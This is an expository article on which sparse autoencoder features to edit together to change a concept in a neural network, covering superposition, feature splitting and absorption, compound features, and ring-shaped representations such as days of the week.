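# Which learned features of a neural network should be edited together to change one concept

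## Features, concepts and edits

Feature editing changes a neural network's behavior by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing the trained weights. It comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks. Interpretability methods break a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of learned features. Each feature is active on some inputs and inactive on most, and people label it by looking at the inputs that activate it, such as Chinese text or words for dogs. If the label is right, turning the feature off or up should change the output predictably.

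Suppose someone wants a language model to stop mentioning dogs, or to mention cats instead, and finds a dozen features that seem to concern dogs. One is active on the word "dog", another on puppies, another on a single breed, and a few on sentences with no obvious common theme. If they turn off only the first, the other eleven may keep the model talking about dogs, but turning off all twelve may make it worse at handling wolves, pets, or animals in general. Choosing which ones to edit requires knowing what a feature is and what editing it does.

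### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Image models use small patches of the picture instead of tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Qwen's own developers, covers Qwen language models whose activations contain 2,048 to 5,120 numbers each.

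Most work on editing assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation for an input $x$ is roughly a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction for some property, such as "is in French", and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has it. Adding a multiple of $w_j$ to the activation should then give the model more of that property. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, do not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. They rely on something weaker, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for edits of this kind to have predictable effects. That seems the right amount to claim, though somebody still has to check it for each concept.

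There are far more properties worth representing than there are numbers in the vector, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active. In one example, five features were arranged as a pentagon. This packing, called superposition, caused interference between the features.

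The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two features that are each either on or off. A reader that decodes a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is right unless both are on, when they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in ten thousand. The reader has to be nonlinear, because the best linear reader leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

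The survey's next example places three unit feature directions in a plane at 120° to one another, so any two have an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. If only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, so a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes them and the active feature is recovered exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no method of reading the features can distinguish this from the case where none is active.

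The same arrangement shows why edits have side effects. Suppose the second feature is active at strength 1, and we add one unit of the first direction. The activation is now $w_1 + w_2$, and the second feature's reading falls from 1 to $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, although we didn't edit that feature. Ostermann and colleagues list this among the open problems of editing, since a change aimed at one attribute can alter others when their representations overlap.

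It is less clear how severe this must be. For 32,768 unit directions in a layer of 2,048 dimensions, the standard lower bound that Shi and colleagues cite implies only that the closest pair overlaps by at least about 0.02. Crowding alone therefore does not make any one overlap large. A noticeable side effect requires either particular directions that lie close together or a great many small overlaps that add up.

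### The sparse autoencoder

In a toy model the researcher can read the directions off the weights. In a real network they are unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained on a large sample of activations from one layer. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths,

$$z = \sigma(Uh + a),$$

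where $U$ and $a$ are learned and $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU or something close to it, so that no strength is negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\,\big].$$

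The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, for example the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Raising $\lambda$ shortens the description but makes the reconstruction less accurate, and if $\lambda$ is too low, too many features are active for a person to read. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs do this with $k$ at 50 or 100, out of dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features.

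Learned features never capture all of an activation. Shi and colleagues report that the dictionaries trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of its activations, which could leave up to 35% in the error $e = h - \hat h$. Editing the features cannot change any part of a concept that lies in this error.

### Why features and concepts need not match

Here, a concept is something a person specifies with examples that have it and examples that lack it. A feature is whatever unit the training procedure produces. The loss above has terms for accuracy and brevity, neither of which refers to human concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of a specified structure as a separate outcome from low loss. They add that low reconstruction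 error does not identify a unique dictionary. Several quite different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well. Shi and colleagues call the learned units latents rather than features, because whether they correspond to the network's own features is still to be established.

The loss can favor a dictionary with far too many features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who generated artificial data in 100 dimensions from two clusters, so the correct number of features was two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features scored a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. Real activations are not two round clusters, and the experiment does not show that training on a language model produces such a dictionary.

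The same researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model has to work out which of two named people is receiving something. One yes-or-no attribute about the position of the names was spread over at least ten features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlapped, and the features had no evident meaning. This is one attribute in one small model, but the problem is very close to that of the person with a dozen dog features.

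People can define an unlimited number of concepts (dog, brown dog, brown dog seen from behind), but a dictionary has a finite number of features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states that matching one unit to each concept would require at least as many units as concepts, because no two concepts may share a unit. A larger dictionary may also split a broad feature into narrower ones, and a narrow feature may take over some of the cases that a broad feature would otherwise represent.

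Looking at whole sets of active features does not restore the match between features and concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the resulting changes in active features did not correspond to them. This mismatch appeared with natural text, but on synthetic inputs the sets combined much as one would hope. The overlap between two texts' feature sets did partly follow human conceptual structure, though more weakly than ordinary cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors).

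### Editing one feature

An edit replaces the strength $z_i$ of a feature with some new value $z_i'$. The obvious way to carry this out is to decode the altered strengths and hand the result to the next layer, but that also discards the error $e$, and any change in the output might then come from the loss of $e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

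$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i.$$

If $z_i' = z_i$, nothing happens at all, which is what one wants from an edit that changes nothing.

Suppose a dog feature has strength 4 on some token.

- Ablation sets the strength to zero, so $h' = h - 4d_{\text{dog}}$. On a token where the feature was already inactive, ablation does nothing.
- Clamping sets the strength to a fixed value. Clamping to 10 adds $6d_{\text{dog}}$ here, and $10d_{\text{dog}}$ on a token that has nothing to do with dogs.
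- Adding a direction, the simplest form of steering, uses $h' = h + \alpha d_{\text{dog}}$ and ignores the current strength. With $\alpha = 6$ it matches the clamp on this token and differs from it on most others. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses, and can push past the point where ablation would have stopped.
- Swapping takes one feature out and puts another in, for example $h' = h - 4d_{\text{dog}} + 4d_{\text{cat}}$.

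The 4 in front of $d_{\text{cat}}$ is a guess. If the cat feature normally has a strength of 9 in sentences about cats, a strength of 4 will express the concept only weakly, so it is safer to use a value measured on real cat sentences. Strengths also do not transfer between dictionaries. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, doubling a decoder direction and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a strength of 5 can produce different edits in two dictionaries unless both fix the length of their directions.

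Editing a single feature is sometimes enough. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that lapsed into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Its developers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. In another case, they activated a classical-Chinese feature, and a modern story continued in a literary style. These are showcase examples, reported without a success rate. Shi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the well-known clamping demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the experimenters tuned the strengths by hand and presented selected successes. None of these examples shows how often editing one feature works.

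Silencing a feature also may not remove the concept. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, multiplies each selected feature's strength by its average activity on the concept and by a factor $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ ablates the feature, and a negative $\gamma$ pushes the activation the opposite way. *ESSI* then subtracts only the resulting change, as in the formula above. A probe (a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the activation) can still detect the concept through unselected features, and later blocks of the network or the text prompt can bring it back. *ESSI* therefore also measures removal on the finished images.

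### Saying what is to change

It is therefore important to define the concept before looking at the learned features. Someone who looks at the features first will be tempted to define the concept as whatever the most promising feature responds to, and the edit will then succeed by definition.

A usable specification has examples with the concept, matched examples without it, and a list of what must stay the same. None of these requires an SAE. Ostermann and colleagues describe a standard method, difference-in-means, which averages the activations over each set of examples and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. An edit is specific to the extent that it leaves everything off target alone, so judging specificity requires the list of things to preserve. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) gives an image-generation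 example where this list is easy to write. The prompt describes a dark-haired girl with blue eyes on a boat, in a red t-shirt and a cap, and the edit changes her hair colour to blond. The eyes, the boat and the clothes should stay the same.

Which features belong on the list depends on the purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a feature for a grammatical distinction should persist when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not. They also compare two projects that edit information about which language a text is in. One removes this information to improve search across languages, and the other strengthens it to control which language a model writes in.

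A concept's level in its hierarchy matters just as much. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a hierarchy of concepts as nested sets, so every input about a dog is also about an animal and ideally activates both concepts. Removing "dog" while keeping "animal" therefore calls for different examples than removing "animal" while keeping "dog".

| | Remove dog, keep animal | Remove animal, keep dog |
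|---|---|---|
| Examples with the concept | Sentences about dogs | Sentences about dogs, cats, horses, herring |
| Matched examples without it | The same sentences about other animals | The same sentences about tractors, chairs, oak trees |
| What must stay unchanged | That the thing is an animal; everything about cats and horses | What is particular to dogs: barking, breeds, leads, the word itself |

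The choice of matched examples largely determines which concept an edit changes. In the additive picture, the activation for a dog sentence contains $w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}$ plus the context. Subtracting the activation for the same sentence about a chair cancels the context but leaves $w_{\text{animal}}$ in the difference, so an edit along that difference would also remove some of "animal". Subtracting activations for sentences about cats and horses instead cancels $w_{\text{animal}}$ too. To isolate "animal" rather than "dog", the positive examples should cover many species, so that what is peculiar to each averages out and the shared part remains.

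In "remove animal, keep dog", dog sentences are among both the inputs to change and the inputs to protect, so the specification has to name behaviours as well as inputs. After the edit, the model should still associate dogs with barking but no longer classify them as animals. Ablating a single "animal" feature might do that, if the dictionary has one and it is active on dogs. If the dog feature has taken over part of the animal direction, this ablation will miss that part, and ablating the dog feature in the other task will remove that part too, which is more than the task requires.

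## Why a broad concept is divided among narrower features

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder can favor an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs, so this gap does not necessarily mean that training went wrong. The loss can also favor a dictionary with no "animal" feature at all. Which features belong in a group depends on which of these has happened.

### Feature splitting

In a dictionary of 768 features for GPT-2 small, one feature is active on the names of the days of the week. A dictionary of 49,152 features for the same model has separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus a few that cover several days. The direction of the single weekday feature is close to the average of the directions for the individual days. This is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. (The days also seem to form a circle in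 activation space, which takes more than one direction to represent and can itself cause splitting.)

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of such a split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier limited to $k$ features, then allowed it one more. They counted the extra feature as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's positives that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) For "L", going from one feature to two raised the score by about 0.08. For "N", extra features made almost no difference.

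When a split is this clean, the group consists of all the children, because the concept is present whenever any of them is active. An edit to "weekday" therefore has to include the feature for every weekday, and an edit that omits the Thursday feature won't affect Thursdays. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, since the pieces are easy to recognize and some tasks may require the separate versions.

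*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses the opposite rule, counting an input only when every feature in the set is active on it. This rule doesn't help reassemble weekdays, because hardly any token is both Monday and Tuesday, but it can narrow a concept. However, if the activations for some other animals lie between those for dogs, no such combination of ordinary ReLU features can include all the dogs and exclude those animals. A larger dictionary therefore does not guarantee a way to separate a child concept from the rest of its parent.

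### Feature absorption

The main example in *A is for Absorption* is harder to spot. At layer 3 of the same model, one dictionary has a feature that seems to detect tokens that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 and is active on most of them, but not on "short". A different feature, for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active there instead.

The model can still name the first letter of "short", so Chanin and colleagues looked for where that information was represented. They trained a linear probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with the decoder direction of the "short" feature. The cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

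They then ablated features one at a time and measured the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature reduced this gap by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by even 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature before ablating it, the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the "short" feature was supplying the first letter for this token.

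This is feature absorption. Listing the inputs that activate the S feature most strongly would never reveal it, because "short" isn't among them. The group for "starts with S" must therefore include the parent feature and every child that has absorbed part of it, even if the children's labels have nothing to do with spelling.

The same researchers also tried to change which first letter the model gave. They set the main feature for the true letter to zero and set the main feature for another letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the effect varied widely between tokens, with some changing completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not establish that it was the cause.

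### Two dictionaries for the same activations

A small example shows why training would favor this arrangement. Suppose a model has three true directions, animal $(1,0,0)$, dog $(0,1,0)$ and bird $(0,0,1)$. Text about dogs has the activation $(1,1,0)$, since dogs are animals. Dictionary A contains the three true directions. Dictionary B contains animal, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, so its dog and bird features each include some of the animal direction.

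| Text about | Activation | Strengths in A | Strengths in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in general | $(1,0,0)$ | animal 1 (sum 1) | animal 1 (sum 1) |
| Dogs | $(1,1,0)$ | animal 1, dog 1 (sum 2) | dog 1.41 (sum 1.41) |
| Birds | $(1,0,1)$ | animal 1, bird 1 (sum 2) | bird 1.41 (sum 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If 40% of the text is about dogs, 40% about birds and 20% about animals in general, the feature strengths sum to an average of 1.8 for A and 1.33 for B. B therefore has the lower loss for any positive penalty weight, even though a person would want A.

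B's animal feature must not activate on text about dogs or birds. Its encoder can achieve this by computing $h_1 - h_2 - h_3$, where $h_1, h_2, h_3$ are the three numbers in the activation. The result is 1 for text about animals in general and 0 for text about dogs or birds, so in effect the feature detects "animal, but neither dog nor bird". Its decoder direction is still pure animal, so anyone who looked only at the decoder would not notice that the feature misses dogs and birds.

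Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features does not remove the incentive. If only one feature can be active at a time, A must omit either the dog part or the animal part of dog text, while B still reconstructs both.

### The general argument, and where it weakens

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $f_1$ be the parent direction and $f_2$ the child direction, both of length 1 and at right angles, with a strength of 1 whenever they are present. The child never occurs without the parent. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's feature absorbs:

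- The parent's encoder reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and its decoder adds $f_1$.
- The child's encoder reads $f_2$, and its decoder adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$.

On an input with both, the parent feature has strength $1-\delta$ and the child feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$\hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both parent and child, and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone, the expected sum of strengths is

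$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child occurs at all. Full absorption, $\delta = 1$, has the lowest loss.

At $\delta = 1$ the child's strength is 1 here but 1.41 in dictionary B, because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, and longer directions always permit smaller strengths. The argument doesn't depend on this extra length. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the sum of strengths on an input with both becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

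The proof compares only dictionaries of one particular form and does not show that training produces absorption. To test whether it does, the researchers trained small SAEs on artificial data with four true features in 50 dimensions. When these occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the child's learned feature included the parent's direction, and the parent's learned feature did not activate on inputs containing the child. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features cleanly. An SAE that limited the number of active features showed the same pattern on a slightly larger artificial data set.

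Real concepts do not all have a strength of exactly 1. B's dog feature always adds animal and dog in equal amounts, so if some dog text had the activation $(1.3,1,0)$, the animal feature would have to supply the missing 0.3. The sum of strengths would be 1.71, still less than A's 2.3. If the activation were $(0.7,1,0)$, B could not rebuild it exactly, because strengths cannot be negative and so the animal feature could not subtract the extra 0.3.

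In training, this leads to partial absorption. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's true strength a little, its learned feature stayed active alongside the child, but at a strength of 0.22 instead of the 1 it would have had alone. When the parent's true strength dropped to 0.75, the feature was inactive. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's learned feature had a strength of 0.67 when both were present. Detecting partial absorption therefore requires comparing the animal feature's strength on dogs with its strength on other animals, not just checking whether it is active on dogs.

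### Measuring absorption

To find out how common absorption is in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for first letters:

1. Train a linear probe for a letter, and find the main feature for that letter, or the several main features if it has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every other feature on the model's ability to name the letter.
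4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe gets right. Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of openly available ones for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the study on two other small models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates.

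The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary because the researchers chose them by looking at the data. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where two child features share the absorbed direction or the parent feature is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has already moved the information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer, so ablation at the word no longer has an effect.

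First letters are also unusually easy to study because every token has one and a program can check it. For concepts like "animal" or "deception", somebody has to label the examples, and the absorption rate for letters does not indicate the rate for those concepts. The first-letter result is therefore strong evidence that absorption exists in real models, but weak evidence of how much it will affect a particular group of features.

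### Composition

In absorption one concept implies the other, but the sparsity penalty can also merge unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pictures that vary in color (red, green, blue) and shape (circle, square, triangle). A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for every combination, and use only one for the same picture, which is sparser but leaves no feature for "blue".

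A method called stitching tests whether this happens in practice. It adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one for the same activations and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary and should replace the similar features there instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so the GPT-2 small experiment treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

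In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction was also considerably worse on text where that feature is active. A person who wanted to edit "make sure" with the smaller dictionary might not find a suitable group of features, because much of the concept could lie in the reconstruction error.

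Some of the features that did have matches resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once. Splitting alone would not produce these, because it divides a single feature of the smaller dictionary into several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues investigated them with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained 2,304 meta-features to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-features active for each direction.

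The "Einstein" feature decomposed into components for scientist, Germany and famous person, and a few others, including space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The components of "Rugby" included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The components resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size as the meta-SAE. Replacing each component with the nearest feature from such a dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

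The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. To test whether the components made sense, the researchers gave a language model their descriptions and asked it which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the descriptions are related to the feature, but not that changing the "Germany" component of the Einstein feature would change what a model writes about Germany.

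Whole features may be the wrong unit to edit, because one feature can combine several concepts. The Einstein feature would belong to the groups for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the dictionary cannot be divided into groups that don't overlap. An edit to "Germany" should act on the component that many features share, because ablating all of those features would also remove Einstein.

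Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken down into smaller ones. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones contain units that can be broken down further, so they conclude that no single size gives canonical units. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. They tested two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

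### Whether there is a right set of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that a set of atomic features may well exist, and that splitting and absorption occur when a dictionary is too small or allows too few active features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, that the strengths of these directions can be recovered from the activation, and that every combination of $K$ directions occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$ active ones on some inputs.

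This argument depends largely on the assumption that strengths vary. A "blue square" feature adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it is efficient only if that ratio never changes. The same is true of the dog feature in dictionary B.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common atomic features first, and recover more of them as the dictionary grows. This gives a different explanation of splitting, which they illustrate with pets, dogs and cats. It also applies to the animal example if text is about dogs and birds equally often. With room for one feature, the best direction is $(2,1,1)/\sqrt6$, which is mostly animal with some dog and some bird. It is also the average direction of the two kinds of text, much as the weekday feature was close to the average of the days. With room for two features, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$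 and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ reconstruct both kinds of text fully, and no feature covers all animals. With room for three, animal, dog and bird can each have their own feature.

So a parent feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when it grows further. The researchers tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For inputs that start with "a", they measured what share of the cases the best "a" feature found:

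| Features in the dictionary | Starts with "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the "a" direction. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one, which suggests that the limit on active features matters more than dictionary size. Across three hierarchies (letter prefixes, places and species), dictionaries of the two largest sizes were best at recovering both parents and children. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features also had a match in every larger one.

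That last figure is less reassuring than it seems, because Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The pure dog direction $(0,1,0)$ and the compound $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ have a similarity of 0.707, so a feature can count as the same even though it now has equal animal and dog components.

The results also don't settle whether absorption goes away inside language models, where people make edits. Peng and colleagues studied finished text embeddings, while Chanin and colleagues and Leask and colleagues studied activations inside language models. Peng and colleagues also raised their SAEs' limit on active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared used between 35 and 44 active features on average, whatever their size, so if the atomic theory is right, the larger ones should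 contain compounds. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment with more active features would be a fair test of that theory.

However, Chanin and colleagues found that when more features were active in the Gemma dictionaries, the main letter features covered more of the true cases but were also active on more wrong ones. Their partial-absorption experiment also showed that a penalty on the sum of strengths rewards absorption even when strengths vary. I would therefore check whether parent features return in a given dictionary rather than assume that they generally do in large ones.

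Even where the parent feature does return, the theory guarantees only that parent and child features are active on the right inputs. Their directions can still be mixed. For instance, a dictionary could represent dog text as 1.5 times the animal feature plus a dog feature with direction $(-0.5,1,0)$, which again gives $(1,1,0)$. Both features would look correct on any list of activating examples, but ablating the dog feature would also raise the animal component from 1 to 1.5.

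Which features belong in the group therefore depends on the dictionary. In the prefix example, a single feature covers nearly all of "a" in a dictionary of 512 features. At 2,048, the group has to include the parent and the children that absorbed it, and at 131,072 one feature is again nearly enough. Anyone who switches to a dictionary with a different size or a different limit on active features has to find the group again.

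## Concepts that need more than one direction

A sentence can be more or less about dogs, so a single direction with a varying strength can represent "dog" reasonably well. Days of the week are different values of one concept rather than different amounts of it, and their order repeats. If all seven days lay in order along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a ring, every day can lie next to its neighbors, but a position on a ring takes two coordinates, so the concept needs two directions.

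Activations for other concepts form other shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, for prompts that differed mainly in one value, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Temperatures and ages lay along lines, years along a helix (the shape of a spring), and colors on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. When the shape is curved, the features edited together have to specify a position on it, and changing only one of them may produce an activation that doesn't correspond to any day, year or color.

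### Rings for days and months

The best-known examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They expected an SAE that had to rebuild a ring to learn many features pointing at different parts of it, with similar decoder directions for neighboring parts. Their search of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had three steps:

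1. Compute the cosine similarity between decoder directions, drop every link below a threshold, and treat each set of features that is still linked as a cluster. (They also used a second clustering method.)
2. Rebuild activations from ordinary text using only the features in one cluster, skipping inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Find the directions in which the rebuilt points vary most, and look for shapes there.

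Features on opposite sides of a ring point in very different directions, but a chain of neighbors can still link them into one cluster. The search found rings for days, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, each in calendar order, and rings for days and months in Mistral. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an overall intensity that set the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

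A ring on a plot could still be two separate one-dimensional features that happen to share a picture. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

as the latitude and longitude of a place might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, where $b$ stays fixed in one of the cases. Their example is a set of dog breeds with a separate direction for each.

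A ring can't be reduced in either way. Whichever way the axes are rotated, a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, so the two are not independent. It is less obvious that the days of the week are not a mixture, because a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday. If seven dog breeds each had their own direction, the coordinate for one breed would be zero for the other six. But the seven days are at the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line passes through at most two corners, so no coordinate can be constant for most of the days.

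Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two axes over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, the combined score ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the scores another way put months 105th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores agree with their judgment, but not that the other high-scoring clusters mean anything to a person. They say they don't know why they found so few interpretable clusters.

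To test whether language models use the rings of days and months in their activations, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the rings too, so a ring in the activations does not guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

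Researchers trained a probe on Mistral and Llama to read a day's position on the ring, moved that position to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the ring position was enough to determine the answer. The researchers averaged out the rest because it might contain backup copies of the day. An ordinary edit would leave any such copies in place, so this experiment does not show whether moving the ring position alone would work.

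They also tried the plane from the SAE cluster. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in this plane put the new day's score ahead of the old day's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task. When they used each plane at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. So a group of features can identify the right plane to edit even if editing any single feature in the group would be wrong.

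Activations can also fall between the days on the ring. In Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than the usual Monday activation did, and "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday.

### How many directions a ring can take up

Two directions are enough to describe a ring, yet SAEs often use many more. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), gives a geometric reason. Suppose a concept occupies a subspace of $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and at most $k$ features may be active for it on any one input, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To rebuild every value to within an error of $\varepsilon$, a dictionary needs at least

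$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the subspace the values fill.

The proof is a counting argument. Any $k$ directions can reach only a flat slice of the subspace with at most $k$ dimensions. Among activations of length $t$, the share within $\varepsilon$ of that slice is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of $N$ directions. For every value to be within $\varepsilon$ of one of these slices, $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ must be at least some constant, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

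For a ring with one active feature, $d=2$ and $k=1$, so the exponent is 1 and reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many directions. In three dimensions, the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many directions with one active feature, but about three times as many with two. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough to rebuild every value exactly.

Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 1, only one direction is active at a time, and the permitted error is 0.1. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from a direction is $\sin\varphi$ away from the nearest point that direction can reach, so the angle can be at most $\arcsin 0.1$, or about 5.74°.

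- If strengths can be negative, each direction covers an arc of 11.48° in front and another behind, or 22.96° in total. Covering 360° takes 15.7 such directions, so 16.
- If strengths cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, each direction covers only the arc in front. That takes 31.4 directions, so 32.
- If two directions at right angles can be active together with signed strengths, 2 are enough, and the error is zero.

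If strengths can't be negative, as in an SAE, the exact solution needs at least three directions, for example three set 120° apart with two active at a time. The realistic comparison is therefore 32 directions against 3.

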